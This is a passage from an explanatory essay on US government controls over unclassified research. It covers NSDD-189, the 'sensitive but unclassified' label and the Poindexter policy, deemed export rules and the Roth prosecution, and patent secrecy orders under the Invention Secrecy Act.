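Defenders of the partner rules can answer that NSDD-189 was about information. Its title refers to the "transfer" of scientific and technical information, and its stated purpose is to set policy for controlling the flow of that information. None of the partner rules requires an official to approve a manuscript, and NSF's policy now makes results public sooner. In their view, the government is deciding which collaborations to pay for, as funders always do.

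They can also appeal to the Corson panel's view that people pass on know-how mainly by working together, not through papers. If that is right, a ban on joint projects deals with the more dangerous channel and still allows publication, the safer one. This is a good argument for restrictions in fields where know-how has direct military uses. It is a weaker argument for a ban that covers every field, and it doesn't show that a particular partner has misused anything.

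The legal answer depends on the rule. The defense prohibition is compatible with the directive because Congress enacted it and the directive makes an exception for statutes. Critics in 1986 expected agencies to use that exception to control information under older laws. Congress has since used the exception to pass new laws that control partnerships, including Section 238, which names fundamental research.

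NSF's ban is harder to reconcile with the directive. In its letter, NSF relies on its own judgment that lesser measures are insufficient and cites no statute requiring so broad a ban. It could argue that its general power to set grant conditions is enough, or that the choice of partners isn't part of the "conduct" of research. If the first argument were accepted, almost any agency restriction would qualify for the exception. The second conflicts with how the Defense Department read the policy in 2008. But researchers can't enforce the directive in court, so NSF may never have to make either argument.

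On balance, the directive still protects the right to publish unclassified results of federally funded research, which was its main purpose. Its protection for conducting research with foreign partners has become weak and could soon become weaker. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a Senate bill, would forbid using any federal research award to collaborate with listed foreign entities. If it passed, NSF would have the statute it now lacks, and a ban across all federally funded science would fit within the directive's exception.

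## The category of "sensitive but unclassified" information

The label "sensitive but unclassified" covered information that did not qualify for classification but that an agency wanted to withhold or restrict. Officials were already using it when Reagan signed NSDD-189, which left agencies a choice between classifying fundamental research and leaving it open. In 1986 the White House tried to apply a very broad version of the label across the government, but gave up within five months. Agencies continued to use the label, and it spread after the attacks of September 2001.

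### How the label differs from classification

Classification has authorized officials, set criteria, clearances and declassification procedures, but agencies shared no equivalents for information labeled "sensitive but unclassified." Knezo (2003), in *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls on Scientific and Technical Information*, found no statute that defined the term and no uniform rules for using it. Each agency could decide what was sensitive, who could see it and what happened to employees who released it, and no general rule required an agency to ever remove the label.

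An agency could label information sensitive on its own, at any time, whereas any limits in the Corson panel's gray area needed a written agreement. In practice, this mattered mostly for information that the government or its contractors held. The dispute in the 1980s was over whether the label would also apply to privately held information.

### The NSA's role in civilian computer security

In 1977 President Carter ordered agencies to protect unclassified communications "that could be useful to an adversary", but did not define them further. Reagan expanded the policy on September 17, 1984, when he signed *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, a directive known as NSDD-145. It required agencies to protect computer systems holding sensitive but unclassified information if losing that information could harm national security. The NSA's director became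 "National Manager", with authority to review and approve all security standards for these systems. The directive also required officials to identify sensitive information that the government did not own and encourage companies to protect it.

In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 federal computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable to fraud, abuse and error. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step. But GAO's witness warned Congress that nobody had defined "sensitive". As written, the term could cover the Transportation Department's records on hazardous materials or the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy.

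Members of Congress objected to military control of civilian systems. The committee that wrote detailed policy under the directive had 22 voting members, 12 of them from defense and intelligence agencies. Representative Dan Glickman pointed out that the White House could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive.

### The Poindexter policy

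On October 29, 1986, Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, defined the category in his *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications*. Information was sensitive if its disclosure, loss or misuse "could adversely affect national security or other Federal Government interests". Those interests included economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and technological information. The Pentagon had previously used "sensitive" for a much smaller category, unclassified information under its control that was subject to export restrictions. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, told Congress that the new definition covered any data "that anyone would spend money on".

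The policy required agencies and their contractors to secure their computer systems, and it left each agency head to decide what was sensitive. It did not mention commercial databases or order anyone to deny information to the public. Francis Sobieszczyk, a Defense Department official responsible for scientific information, said the policy affected only the department's own databases and communications links.

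A Pentagon paper of September 1984 claimed, without citing evidence, that public databases saved Soviet military industries years of research. It recommended screening every candidate entry and keeping sensitive government information out of them. On November 11, 1986, Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon official, told the database industry's trade association that the only question was where the government would apply controls. Physics Today's *Making waves* reported that her speech was the first public sign of the policy, which the White House had never announced.

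Defense and intelligence officials also visited Mead Data Central, which ran the Lexis and Nexis databases, to discuss foreign access to its services. In a counterintelligence effort called the Library Awareness Program, FBI agents asked staff at technical libraries in New York to watch for readers who might be working for the Soviet Union. Librarians at Columbia University refused in 1987. The FBI program did not depend on Poindexter's policy, but in both cases officials treated the use of openly available scientific literature as a security problem.

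Physicists had a direct interest in the outcome because the American Institute of Physics put abstracts from some 90 journals into a commercial database. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) raised the concern that operators would have to turn away users whom officials suspected of passing information to the Soviet bloc. The text of the policy did not go that far, but the Pentagon's 1984 paper envisioned controls that did.

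### Withdrawal and the Computer Security Act

At House hearings on February 26, 1987, Mead's president, Jack Simpson, said that no "magical transformation" occurred when someone typed unclassified information into a computer, and that information harmless in print was also harmless in a database. A witness from the IEEE, the engineering society, argued that American industry depended on the free exchange of unclassified research.

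Poindexter had by then lost his job over the Iran-contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran. He refused to testify voluntarily about the computer policy, so a House subcommittee subpoenaed him. On March 17 he invoked his right against self-incrimination four times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Scolded as He Takes 5th on New Subject* (1987). His successor, Frank Carlucci, had rescinded the policy the day before.

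It is hard to tell how much of the withdrawal was due to the critics' arguments and how much to politics. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill, *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), attributed it partly to the witnesses' opposition. But the scandal had already weakened the White House and brought it under criticism for secrecy, and it had little reason to defend an unpopular policy whose author was under investigation.

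The Computer Security Act, which became law on January 8, 1988, gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for protecting sensitive information in most civilian federal computer systems. The NSA would give technical advice, and the bureau could decide how much of it to follow. The NSA's director had told Congress that the bill would duplicate his agency's work, and the CIA's internal memorandum *Update on Computer Security Legislation* had recommended letting the NSA lead the opposition.

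The act's definition of sensitive information was almost as broad as Poindexter's. It covered unclassified information whose loss or misuse could harm "the national interest or the conduct of Federal programs", as well as personal privacy, and the IEEE's witness objected to its breadth too. Congress limited what agencies could do with the label instead of narrowing the definition. The act gave them no authority to withhold records requested under the Freedom of Information Act, or to control information that was privately owned or already public.

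NSDD-145 remained in force after the Poindexter policy ended. Agres reported later in 1987, in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data*, that the NSA was still setting information policy under the directive. President George H. W. Bush rescinded most of it in July 1990.

### The mosaic argument

The main argument for restricting unclassified information is that harmless facts can become dangerous when combined, as pieces of a mosaic form a picture. NSDD-145 relied on this idea. Suppose a foreign analyst wants to know whether the Navy is developing a quieter propeller. One database lists a contract for a water tunnel, another has an abstract about bubbles forming on propeller blades, and a third shows that a shipyard bought an unusual milling machine. None of these facts is secret, but together they might reveal the project and its location.

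The argument assumes that unclassified facts can together reveal a secret, which is plausible. Physics Today's example was *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, which the magazine's editors maintained came entirely from open literature. The argument also assumes that an adversary can find the right facts among millions of others. Computer searches were making this easier, as the Senate Intelligence Committee warned in October 1986.

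Two further premises are harder to defend. The first is that withholding some of the facts prevents the adversary from completing the picture. This is false if the same facts are in libraries or foreign journals. The second is that the security gained is worth more than the loss to American scientists and companies, who search the same databases for their own work. Opponents of the Poindexter policy argued that limiting access would hurt the United States more than its adversaries.

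The argument also has no obvious limit. An official can't know which facts an adversary already has, so any remaining fact might be the one the adversary needs. The Navy took the argument this far in 1995, when it declared all unclassified information on its systems sensitive, citing its mission, its connected computers and the risk of aggregation. That may be a reasonable basis for requiring passwords on every computer, but it doesn't help officials decide which documents to withhold from the public.

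A narrower version of the argument avoids this problem. Under a classification order that President Clinton issued in 1995, officials could classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination revealed something that itself met the standard for secrecy, though the individual facts stayed open. The rule required officials to identify the secret they were protecting, but it didn't stop an outsider from assembling the same compilation.

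Courts have been fairly receptive to mosaic arguments about the government's own files. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers in an old program, accepting that apparently trivial details can help a foreign intelligence service identify a source. The case concerned whether the agency had to release its records, and it gave the government no power over facts that were already public.

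### The label returns after 2001

By 1997 a federal commission had counted at least 52 different markings on unclassified information. Agencies had also adopted incompatible definitions of "sensitive but unclassified." The State Department applied the term to anything exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Energy Department used wording almost identical to Poindexter's, long after the White House had withdrawn his.

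After the September 11 attacks, the main worry shifted from Soviet weapons designers to terrorists. On March 19, 2002, White House chief of staff Andrew Card gave agencies 90 days to review how they protected information about weapons of mass destruction and other sensitive subjects. Accompanying guidance urged them to consider every applicable exemption when someone requested such information under the Freedom of Information Act. It also told them to weigh, case by case, the benefits of exchanging scientific information. The Center for Effective Government's *Whitehouse Memo Orders Review of Information Procedures* criticized both documents for not defining "sensitive".

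The same month, the Defense Department circulated a draft regulation that would have extended information controls to basic and applied research. The presidents of the National Academies responded that the government should keep using classification rather than develop a vaguer category for research results. They argued that both science and security would suffer without a clear line between what scientists could and could not publish.

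One hard case was a paper on how vulnerable the milk supply was to attack, which the academy's own journal decided to publish. Stewart Simonson, a senior health official, said through a spokesman that he regretted the decision and that his department would have to deal with the consequences if the academy was wrong. Cases like this are the best argument for a middle category. Dairies and health officials need to read about such a weakness to fix it, but most of them have no clearances and could not read the paper if it were classified. However, a label on government documents would not have helped, because the journal was private.

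### Counting the contract clauses

Agencies had more control over researchers they paid. The Army Research Laboratory, the Energy Department and the Federal Aviation Administration, among others, sometimes wrote publication restrictions into unclassified research contracts. Universities objected that this violated NSDD-189. President George W. Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, thought the Defense Department's clauses were consistent with existing policy, but asked universities to send him examples.

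Two university associations, COGR and the Association of American Universities, surveyed 20 universities over six months and found 103 clauses requiring prepublication review. The survey did not show what share of research awards had such clauses, and the count included clauses that universities had not necessarily accepted. Duke negotiated some of the Defense Department's clauses and turned down other contracts, while MIT refused contracts with such terms. The survey is therefore better evidence that agencies kept asking for restrictions than that they censored much research. The associations repeated it in 2007 and 2008 and found that the clauses were still common enough to cause trouble.

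### Controlled unclassified information

In Executive Order 13556 of November 2010, President Obama ordered agencies to replace their separate labels with a single system called controlled unclassified information (CUI). An agency may apply the CUI marking only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for controls on that type of information. The National Archives keeps a public registry of the permitted categories. If there is significant doubt about whether information qualifies, officials must leave it unmarked.

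Controlled unclassified information (CUI) thus has the common criteria that the "sensitive but unclassified" label lacked. Detailed rules that took effect in 2016 also require agencies to remove the controls as soon as practicable once information no longer needs them. Access still requires no security clearance, only a lawful government purpose. But the CUI registry has more than 100 categories, including export-controlled information and technical data with military uses.

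Most of the recent changes concern contractors' computers. Contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) for the Defense Department must meet security standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, formerly the National Bureau of Standards. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a rule that requires companies and universities to show that they comply before they can win contracts involving CUI. Earlier that year, the government proposed a standard CUI clause for all agencies' contracts.

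Fundamental research and controlled unclassified information (CUI) are supposed to be mutually exclusive. Under the Defense Department's standard contract clause on releasing information, fundamental research "by definition cannot involve" covered defense information, the department's term for most of the CUI in its contracts. This protects open projects from having their results labeled CUI, but it also means that a project can lose its fundamental research status over a small amount of controlled information.

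Suppose the Army pays a university to study how metal parts crack and offers the team drawings of a helicopter gear that are marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI). If the project includes the drawings, the contracting officer can't designate all of it as fundamental research. The team would need secure computers and might need the Army's approval to publish, and its foreign students might need export licenses. The university could instead ask the Army to split the work. The university's students would study cracks in a generic gear and publish everything, while a defense contractor tested the helicopter gear.

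## Deemed exports and foreign researchers in American laboratories

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Sharing information with a foreign student can therefore require an export license even if the information never leaves campus. The rule covers conversations, shared files and training. Exemptions for published information and fundamental research exclude most academic science from the rule, but they don't cover controlled technology that a company or agency lends to a project.

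### How the rule works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) describes "technology" in this rule as the information needed to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. The drawings for building an electron microscope are technology, but the microscope itself is not. Whether the drawings need a license depends on the Commerce Control List, which sets technical thresholds for each kind of item it covers. The rule also applies to source code, but not to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

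A release occurs when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or learns about it in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, enforces this definition, which appears in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A student who walks past a machine usually learns nothing about how to build it, so no release has occurred. A release does occur if a colleague gives her a password and she uses it to read the blueprints. Hands-on training can also be a release, according to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory run by Stanford.

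The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) assign each foreign person to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter and count every citizenship the person has ever held. Green card holders are not foreign persons under either set of rules, so a Chinese engineer no longer needs a license after getting a green card.

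A university or company needs a license to release controlled technology to a foreign person if it would need one to send that technology to the person's country. A Canadian student may therefore be allowed to read a manual that a Chinese student in the same laboratory can't see without a license. Civil fines under the EAR can reach about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

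### Published information and fundamental research

The EAR exempts published technology, meaning technology available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It can be published through open libraries, conferences open to the interested public, or public websites. Authors may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if they intend to make the work public once a journal accepts it. The exemption doesn't cover classified information, some encryption software, or files that let a machine make a gun.

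The exemption for fundamental research protects discussions before publication. It covers technology that "arises during, or results from" research in science, engineering or mathematics, as long as the researchers intend to publish it and are free to. A Chinese student on an open project can see the raw data and argue about them in group meetings years before any paper appears.

A sponsor may read the draft to remove confidential information it supplied, or to protect patent rights if this causes only a temporary delay. If the sponsor can forbid publication for other reasons, the results lose the exemption until that restriction ends. A clause that merely reminds researchers of the government's power to classify doesn't affect the exemption.

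The ITAR exemptions are narrower than those in the EAR. The ITAR protect fundamental research only at accredited American universities, while the EAR also protect it at companies that intend to publish. Under the ITAR definition, which Oklahoma State University quotes, university work stops being fundamental research if the university accepts limits on publishing the results, or if the government pays for the work and imposes specific controls on who may see the results.

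The Commerce Department rewrote its exemptions in June 2016. The old rules had separate provisions for research at universities, federal agencies and companies. The new ones apply the same test to all research, based on whether the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. They also explicitly mention internet posting and drop the words "basic and applied", which the ITAR still use. The revision also settled how to treat someone with two passports. The older text, reproduced in the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, left this unclear because it treated a release as an export to the person's "home country or countries".

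### A student who uses, repairs and redesigns an instrument

The exemption for fundamental research covers a project's results but not controlled technology that someone brings into the project, even if every result will be published. The distinction is easy to miss because the same student may handle both kinds of information in one afternoon.

Suppose a university owns an advanced infrared camera and would need a license to send China the technology for developing, producing or using it. A doctoral student from China joins an openly published study of heat in turbines.

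She begins by operating the camera. Working with equipment is not in itself a release of technology, and the images she takes are results of fundamental research. The operating instructions probably don't require a license either. The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, and the Commerce Department reads the "and" literally, so instructions for operation alone are not "use" technology. (Some entries on the control list name operation or repair separately, and for those items a single activity is enough.)

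The camera then breaks, and the manufacturer sends a confidential service manual. If the manual covers all six activities, the university needs a license before she reads it. If it only explains how to replace a part, the university may not need one. The university could avoid needing a license by having an American technician do the repair, or by using a manual the manufacturer has already published.

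Finally, she wants to redesign the sensor. If the manufacturer lends the team its design files, she needs a license to see them, because they are "development" technology. If she instead designs a new sensor from textbooks and her own experiments, and the team intends to publish the design, it is exempt, even if it is better than the manufacturer's. The exemption would end if the university decided to keep her design secret and license it to a company. Showing it to another Chinese student could then be a deemed export.

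The law thus gives more protection to new ideas than to old manuals, because the exemption is meant to protect open science rather than to keep useful information from foreigners. A university therefore has to know which of its instruments came with controlled documents and who reads those documents.

### Research satellites under arms export rules

In 1999, after reports that American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved satellites from the Commerce Department's export controls to the State Department's. Research satellites, their instruments and related data became subject to the same rules as weapons.

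Universities objected that this undermined NSDD-189. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) argued that the directive covered the conduct of research as well as its results, whereas the ITAR exempted only the resulting public data. The State Department treated the hardware and processes used in the research as military technology. A university building an instrument to study the sun could publish its measurements freely but needed a license for each foreign student who worked on the instrument.

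To apply for licenses, a university had to register as a provider of defense goods or services. COGR feared that registering would amount to admitting that the work was not fundamental research. Even then, the State Department would generally refuse licenses for students from certain countries. Professors also had to sort students by citizenship, although their universities were forbidden to discriminate by national origin.

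According to COGR, researchers in satellite fields were declining to speak at conferences abroad and turning away foreign colleagues. Clauses restricting access had spread to NASA contracts for unclassified studies of propulsion and turbulence, and the issue had come up in an environmental grant. COGR was lobbying for its members and gave no count of lost projects, but its explanation is plausible because faculty faced personal liability, including prison, and many would have avoided work that was probably legal.

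In 2002 the State Department exempted some university satellite research with partners in allied countries, but the exemption did little for Chinese students. The government later moved many satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security licenses them under the Export Administration Regulations.

### The attempt to tighten the rule, 2004 to 2007

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that the department's deemed export rule might not stop sensitive technology from reaching foreign nationals, and recommended two changes.

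One proposal was to judge people by their country of birth. Under the existing rule, an Iranian-born scientist with a Canadian passport could receive technology that an Iranian citizen could not, even though he might have kept close ties to Iran. The other proposal was to change "and" to "or" in the definition of "use". Instructions for any one of the six activities it lists would then count, so a university might need a license just to teach a foreign student to operate a controlled instrument.

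The department asked for public comments on these ideas in March 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2005* lists the request among its outreach work. The department received more than 300 comments, most of them critical. Universities argued that country of birth is a poor indicator of loyalty, since a rule based on it would treat a person who left China as a baby like a recent arrival. They also said that the new definition of "use" would force them to inventory thousands of instruments and check the nationality of everyone trained on them. Much of this equipment was for sale abroad, so a foreign student could learn to operate it at home.

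In May 2006 the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. It kept citizenship as the test for deemed exports and left the word "and" in its definition of "use" technology. It then appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee concluded that the existing system no longer served its purpose and should be replaced.

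The committee wanted stricter protection for far fewer technologies, much like the "high walls around narrow areas" that Corson had favored in 1982. Outside experts would review the control list every year and remove entries that no longer mattered. Companies and universities with good internal safeguards could qualify as "trusted entities" and share technology among their staff with less paperwork. When assessing individuals, officials would consider past residence and associations as well as most recent citizenship.

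The committee and the inspector general agreed that a person's most recent citizenship is a crude test. Birthplace is just as crude, although a person cannot change it. A fuller assessment would be more accurate, but it would take longer and require universities to collect a lot of personal information about their students. The department did not adopt the full replacement the committee proposed, and the 2016 revision made most recent citizenship the explicit test.

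### The prosecution of John Reece Roth

The best-known deemed export case involved John Reece Roth, who taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and was an expert on plasma, or electrically charged gas. This account relies mainly on the Sixth Circuit's appeals opinion, *United States v. Roth* (2011).

In May 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company, to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of small military drones. Roth owned a minority share of the company and worked on the project as a consultant. Daniel Sherman, one of the company's principals, was his former student. The company would design the devices in the first phase, and in the second it would test them in a wind tunnel and then on a nonmilitary aircraft. Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied to the second phase. The contract and subcontract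 also included rules barring foreign nationals from the project, so it was not open university research.

Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, who was Chinese. Sherman objected to Dai, so he and Roth agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Roth saw no need to shield Dai from the data, and Dai eventually got access to the company's weekly reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, which was built for the project to test the plasma devices and collect data. Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian graduate student, had access to it several times.

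As Dai neared the end of his doctorate, Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace him. Sherman resisted, so Roth asked the university's administrators for support. He told Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer, that the project was military but its subject was already in the public domain. Witherspoon concluded that the data were controlled and told him so. Dai was removed from the project, and Witherspoon warned Roth not to take anything from the second phase on his upcoming lecture trip to China.

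Roth left for China on May 16, 2006, with a printed weekly report and a flash drive containing more reports from the project. His laptop held a proposal to the Pentagon's advanced research agency that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. But Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

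A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and one count of wire fraud. The charges came under the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR. He made three arguments on appeal:

- The data and the Force Stand were not defense articles, because he had left the project before anyone put the devices on a military aircraft. The court answered that arms controls cover every stage of developing a weapon, and the project's final goal was a military drone.
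- The government should have had to prove he knew the items were on the munitions list. The court held that it was enough for him to know that his conduct was unlawful.
- He had never opened the proposal on his laptop, so he could not have exported it willfully. The court thought a jury could infer that he knew what was in it, since he had helped write part of it and had discussed the Boeing material with Sherman.

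The Sixth Circuit upheld all the convictions in January 2011. Roth unsuccessfully asked the Supreme Court to review the issue of willfulness, and the Export Law Blog called this "pretty much the end of the road" for him. The Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* gives his sentence as 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release. He began serving it after his appeals ended in 2012 and was released in February 2015. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* describes the case as the first conviction for a deemed export.

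The public-domain argument was weak on these facts, because published papers about plasma devices did not make the Air Force's new test data public. It can be a defense if the data themselves are published. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), a Ninth Circuit case about a man convicted of trying to export defense information to China, the jury instructions required the government to prove that the documents were not in the public domain.

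Roth's case is a poor guide to what happens to a professor who makes an honest mistake. He had signed a contract with explicit restrictions and ignored a direct warning, and the judge instructed the jury to acquit if Roth had acted negligently or in good faith. More broadly, the case shows that a laboratory that accepts a restricted military contract can't treat its first experiments as open science just because the weapon doesn't exist yet.

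### Licenses and enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000 in an average of 38 days and approved 85 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. These totals include deemed exports but consist largely of applications to ship goods, so they don't show how many foreign researchers needed licenses. The bureau's *Deemed Export Licensing Archive* lists separate statistical reports on deemed exports for years through 2021.

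A two-month wait is tolerable for a company hiring a permanent employee. It is a bigger problem for a visiting scholar with a six-month appointment or a student who has to choose a thesis topic. A professor can avoid the wait by giving the foreign student a different project, but the statistics don't record that choice.

The agency's investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025. Its largest recent penalties were for sales to restricted Chinese customers and included $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, and $252 million from the equipment maker Applied Materials. Universities have faced much smaller cases, and the better-known ones concerned shipments. Princeton agreed in 2021 to pay $54,000 over unlicensed exports of animal pathogens, and Indiana University settled a case in 2024 over genetically modified fruit flies.

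Federal auditors have repeatedly criticized how the Commerce Department checks compliance with deemed export rules. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office recommended a program to monitor whether license holders followed their security conditions. In 2011 it reported that the department still had no such program. In 2022 it found that officials had not fully assessed the risk of technology transfer at universities. A senior official told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that the department had since carried out all but one of the recommendations from 2002 and 2022, but the inspector general did not verify this.

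### Is the rule worth its cost?

The security argument for the rule is that an export ban is easy to evade without it. Refusing to license the export of a manufacturing process to a factory in Shanghai achieves little if an engineer can learn the process in California and take it home. Doctoral students also spend years in a laboratory, long enough to pick up the know-how whose transfer worried the Corson panel. A license application lets officials review the recipient before the technology is released, when they can still prevent it.

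Critics reply that the government can't enforce a rule about conversations. Unlike a shipment, which passes through customs, a professor's explanation of a circuit at a whiteboard leaves no record. The government usually depends on the laboratory to recognize controlled technology and report its own plans. A license also can't prevent researchers from taking what they learned home with them. A proposed amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense act, described on Mondaq, tried to address this by requiring universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for listed foreign organizations. Congress did not enact it.

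The rule may also be self-defeating if it drives away people whose work helps the United States more than their knowledge would help a rival. The government accepted a version of this argument in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls exempted deemed exports, so American companies could share the newly restricted technology with Chinese employees in the United States without a license. Officials judged that the benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk that some employees would illegally pass technology to China.

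In the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), auditors did not dispute that judgment, but they objected that the department relied on companies' internal safeguards without checking whether they worked. When the department asked for public comment, most respondents supported the exemption and warned that licensing would interfere with recruitment and force out experienced staff. The department kept the exemption. After the audit, it agreed to take further steps against leaks and planned more outreach to the companies.

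The chip exemption is strong evidence that officials consider the rule too burdensome in at least one important field. It doesn't show that the risk is small, because nobody has measured how much technology Chinese employees take home. The reasoning behind the exemption also applies better to companies than to universities. A chipmaker has commercial reasons to keep designs secret, and its engineers see only what their jobs require. University researchers share information by habit and may not notice that a borrowed manual needs different handling. The rule is therefore easiest to defend for specific design files or manufacturing recipes that the owner can label before lending them, and much harder to defend for general laboratory skills, which nobody can label and which foreign students come to the United States to learn.

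## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid a patent applicant to tell anyone about an invention, whereas deemed export rules limit only which foreigners an American company may tell about its technology. The act covers even applicants who paid for their own research and never saw a classified document. Congress had granted this power during both world wars, and the act extended it to peacetime. In 1978, the patent office issued secrecy orders on George Davida's and Carl Nicolai's encryption devices.

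### From application to order

The patent office screens every new application for subjects that may affect security, such as weapons, nuclear technology and encryption, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency concerned can tell the commissioner of patents to issue a secrecy order, under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*.

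If the invention is wholly private, the commissioner decides whether publishing it might harm national security. If so, he shows the application to the Defense Department and other designated defense agencies, and everyone who reads it signs a dated record. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order.

The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, reported in 2018 that officials had not released the criteria agencies were then using to screen patent applications. In 2012 the patent office asked for public comments on whether it should also withhold patents that could harm the country's economic security. The statute still refers only to national security.

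The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the patent office, describes three types of order:

- The mildest restricts exports. The owner can file for patents in certain friendly countries and disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes.
- A second type is for applications that contain classified information, which the owner must handle like any other classified material.
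- A general order covers everything else, including orders requested by agencies outside the Defense Department.

Examiners keep examining an application under a secrecy order, but they stop once they find it patentable. The patent office won't publish the application or grant the patent until the order ends. Each order lasts a year, and the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The law sets no limit on renewals. Courthouse News describes an application, later owned by Honeywell, whose order the government renewed every year until 2000.

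An owner can ask the patent office to lift or loosen an order, but the office forwards the request to the defense agency for a decision. The owner can also appeal to the secretary of commerce. The patent office expects about five requests a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit a disclosure. Most owners seem either not to object or to think objecting won't help.

Anyone who knowingly violates a secrecy order faces up to $10,000 in fines and two years in prison. The commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, and the owner then loses any claim to compensation. Inventors can't avoid review by applying abroad first, because they need a license and can lose their American patent rights if they file without one. An application filed in the United States counts as a request for that license. The patent office expects nearly 7,000 petitions a year from people who want a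 quick license but have not filed a matching American application.

### Otto Halpern's claim for compensation

The act gives owners a right to compensation for the harm an order causes and for the government's use of the invention. An owner can file a claim as soon as the patent office says it would have granted the patent if not for the order. The agency behind the order can agree to a full settlement. If the two sides can't agree, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. An owner who hasn't filed a claim can instead sue after the patent is issued. People who made the invention as full-time government employees don't have this right to compensation.

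Otto Halpern's case settled whether an inventor could sue while the invention was still secret. Judge Waterman (1958), in *Halpern v. United States*, recounts that Halpern discovered a way to hide objects from radar in 1941 and took it to the government's wartime research office. He developed it at MIT's Radiation Laboratory under a contract that left the original discovery his property. He applied for a patent in March 1945 and received a secrecy order in May. In 1951 the patent office told him that 14 of his claims were allowable. The military departments rejected his requests for compensation, and he sued in 1956.

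The government argued that no court could hear the case until it lifted the order, and that a trial would reveal military secrets. A district judge dismissed the suit, but the appeals court reversed the ruling in August 1958. It held that Halpern could sue at once and that the district court could try the case behind closed doors. It suggested that the stenographers who already typed the Navy's letters about the invention could record the testimony. If such a trial would not seriously risk a leak, the government could not use its state secrets privilege to block it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, Congress would have created a right that existed "only at the mercy of government officials".

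Halpern accepted $340,000 after an 18-year fight, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *American Jewish Scientist Awarded Defense Medal for Radar Invention*. His invention was a radar-absorbing material containing metal flakes. The Defense Department gave him a medal for it the following year. He had asked the court for money, so the court didn't decide whether the secrecy order violated his freedom of speech.

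Halpern had advantages that other inventors lack. He already knew the secret he wanted to discuss in court, and the Navy had publicly treated his invention as important. In *Clift v. United States*, another inventor wanted documents from the National Security Agency's files to support his claim, and the judge ruled them privileged.

Most inventors also have trouble proving what they lost. Investors and customers can't make offers for something the inventor isn't allowed to describe, so there is little evidence of what it would have earned. James Constant applied in 1969 to patent a way of encoding radar signals to identify vehicles. Judge Davis ruled that Constant could seek compensation for lost business even though the secrecy order had not delayed his patent. But after a trial, the court found his evidence of damage too speculative and awarded him nothing, according to Sierra IP Law.

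Payments to private inventors are rare. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* gives one example, a $63,000 settlement in December 2015 with Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two Michigan inventors who had sued the Air Force the year before.

### How many orders there are and how long they last

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the official figures through fiscal 2024. The last column shows the number of orders imposed on private inventors, which officials call "John Doe" orders.

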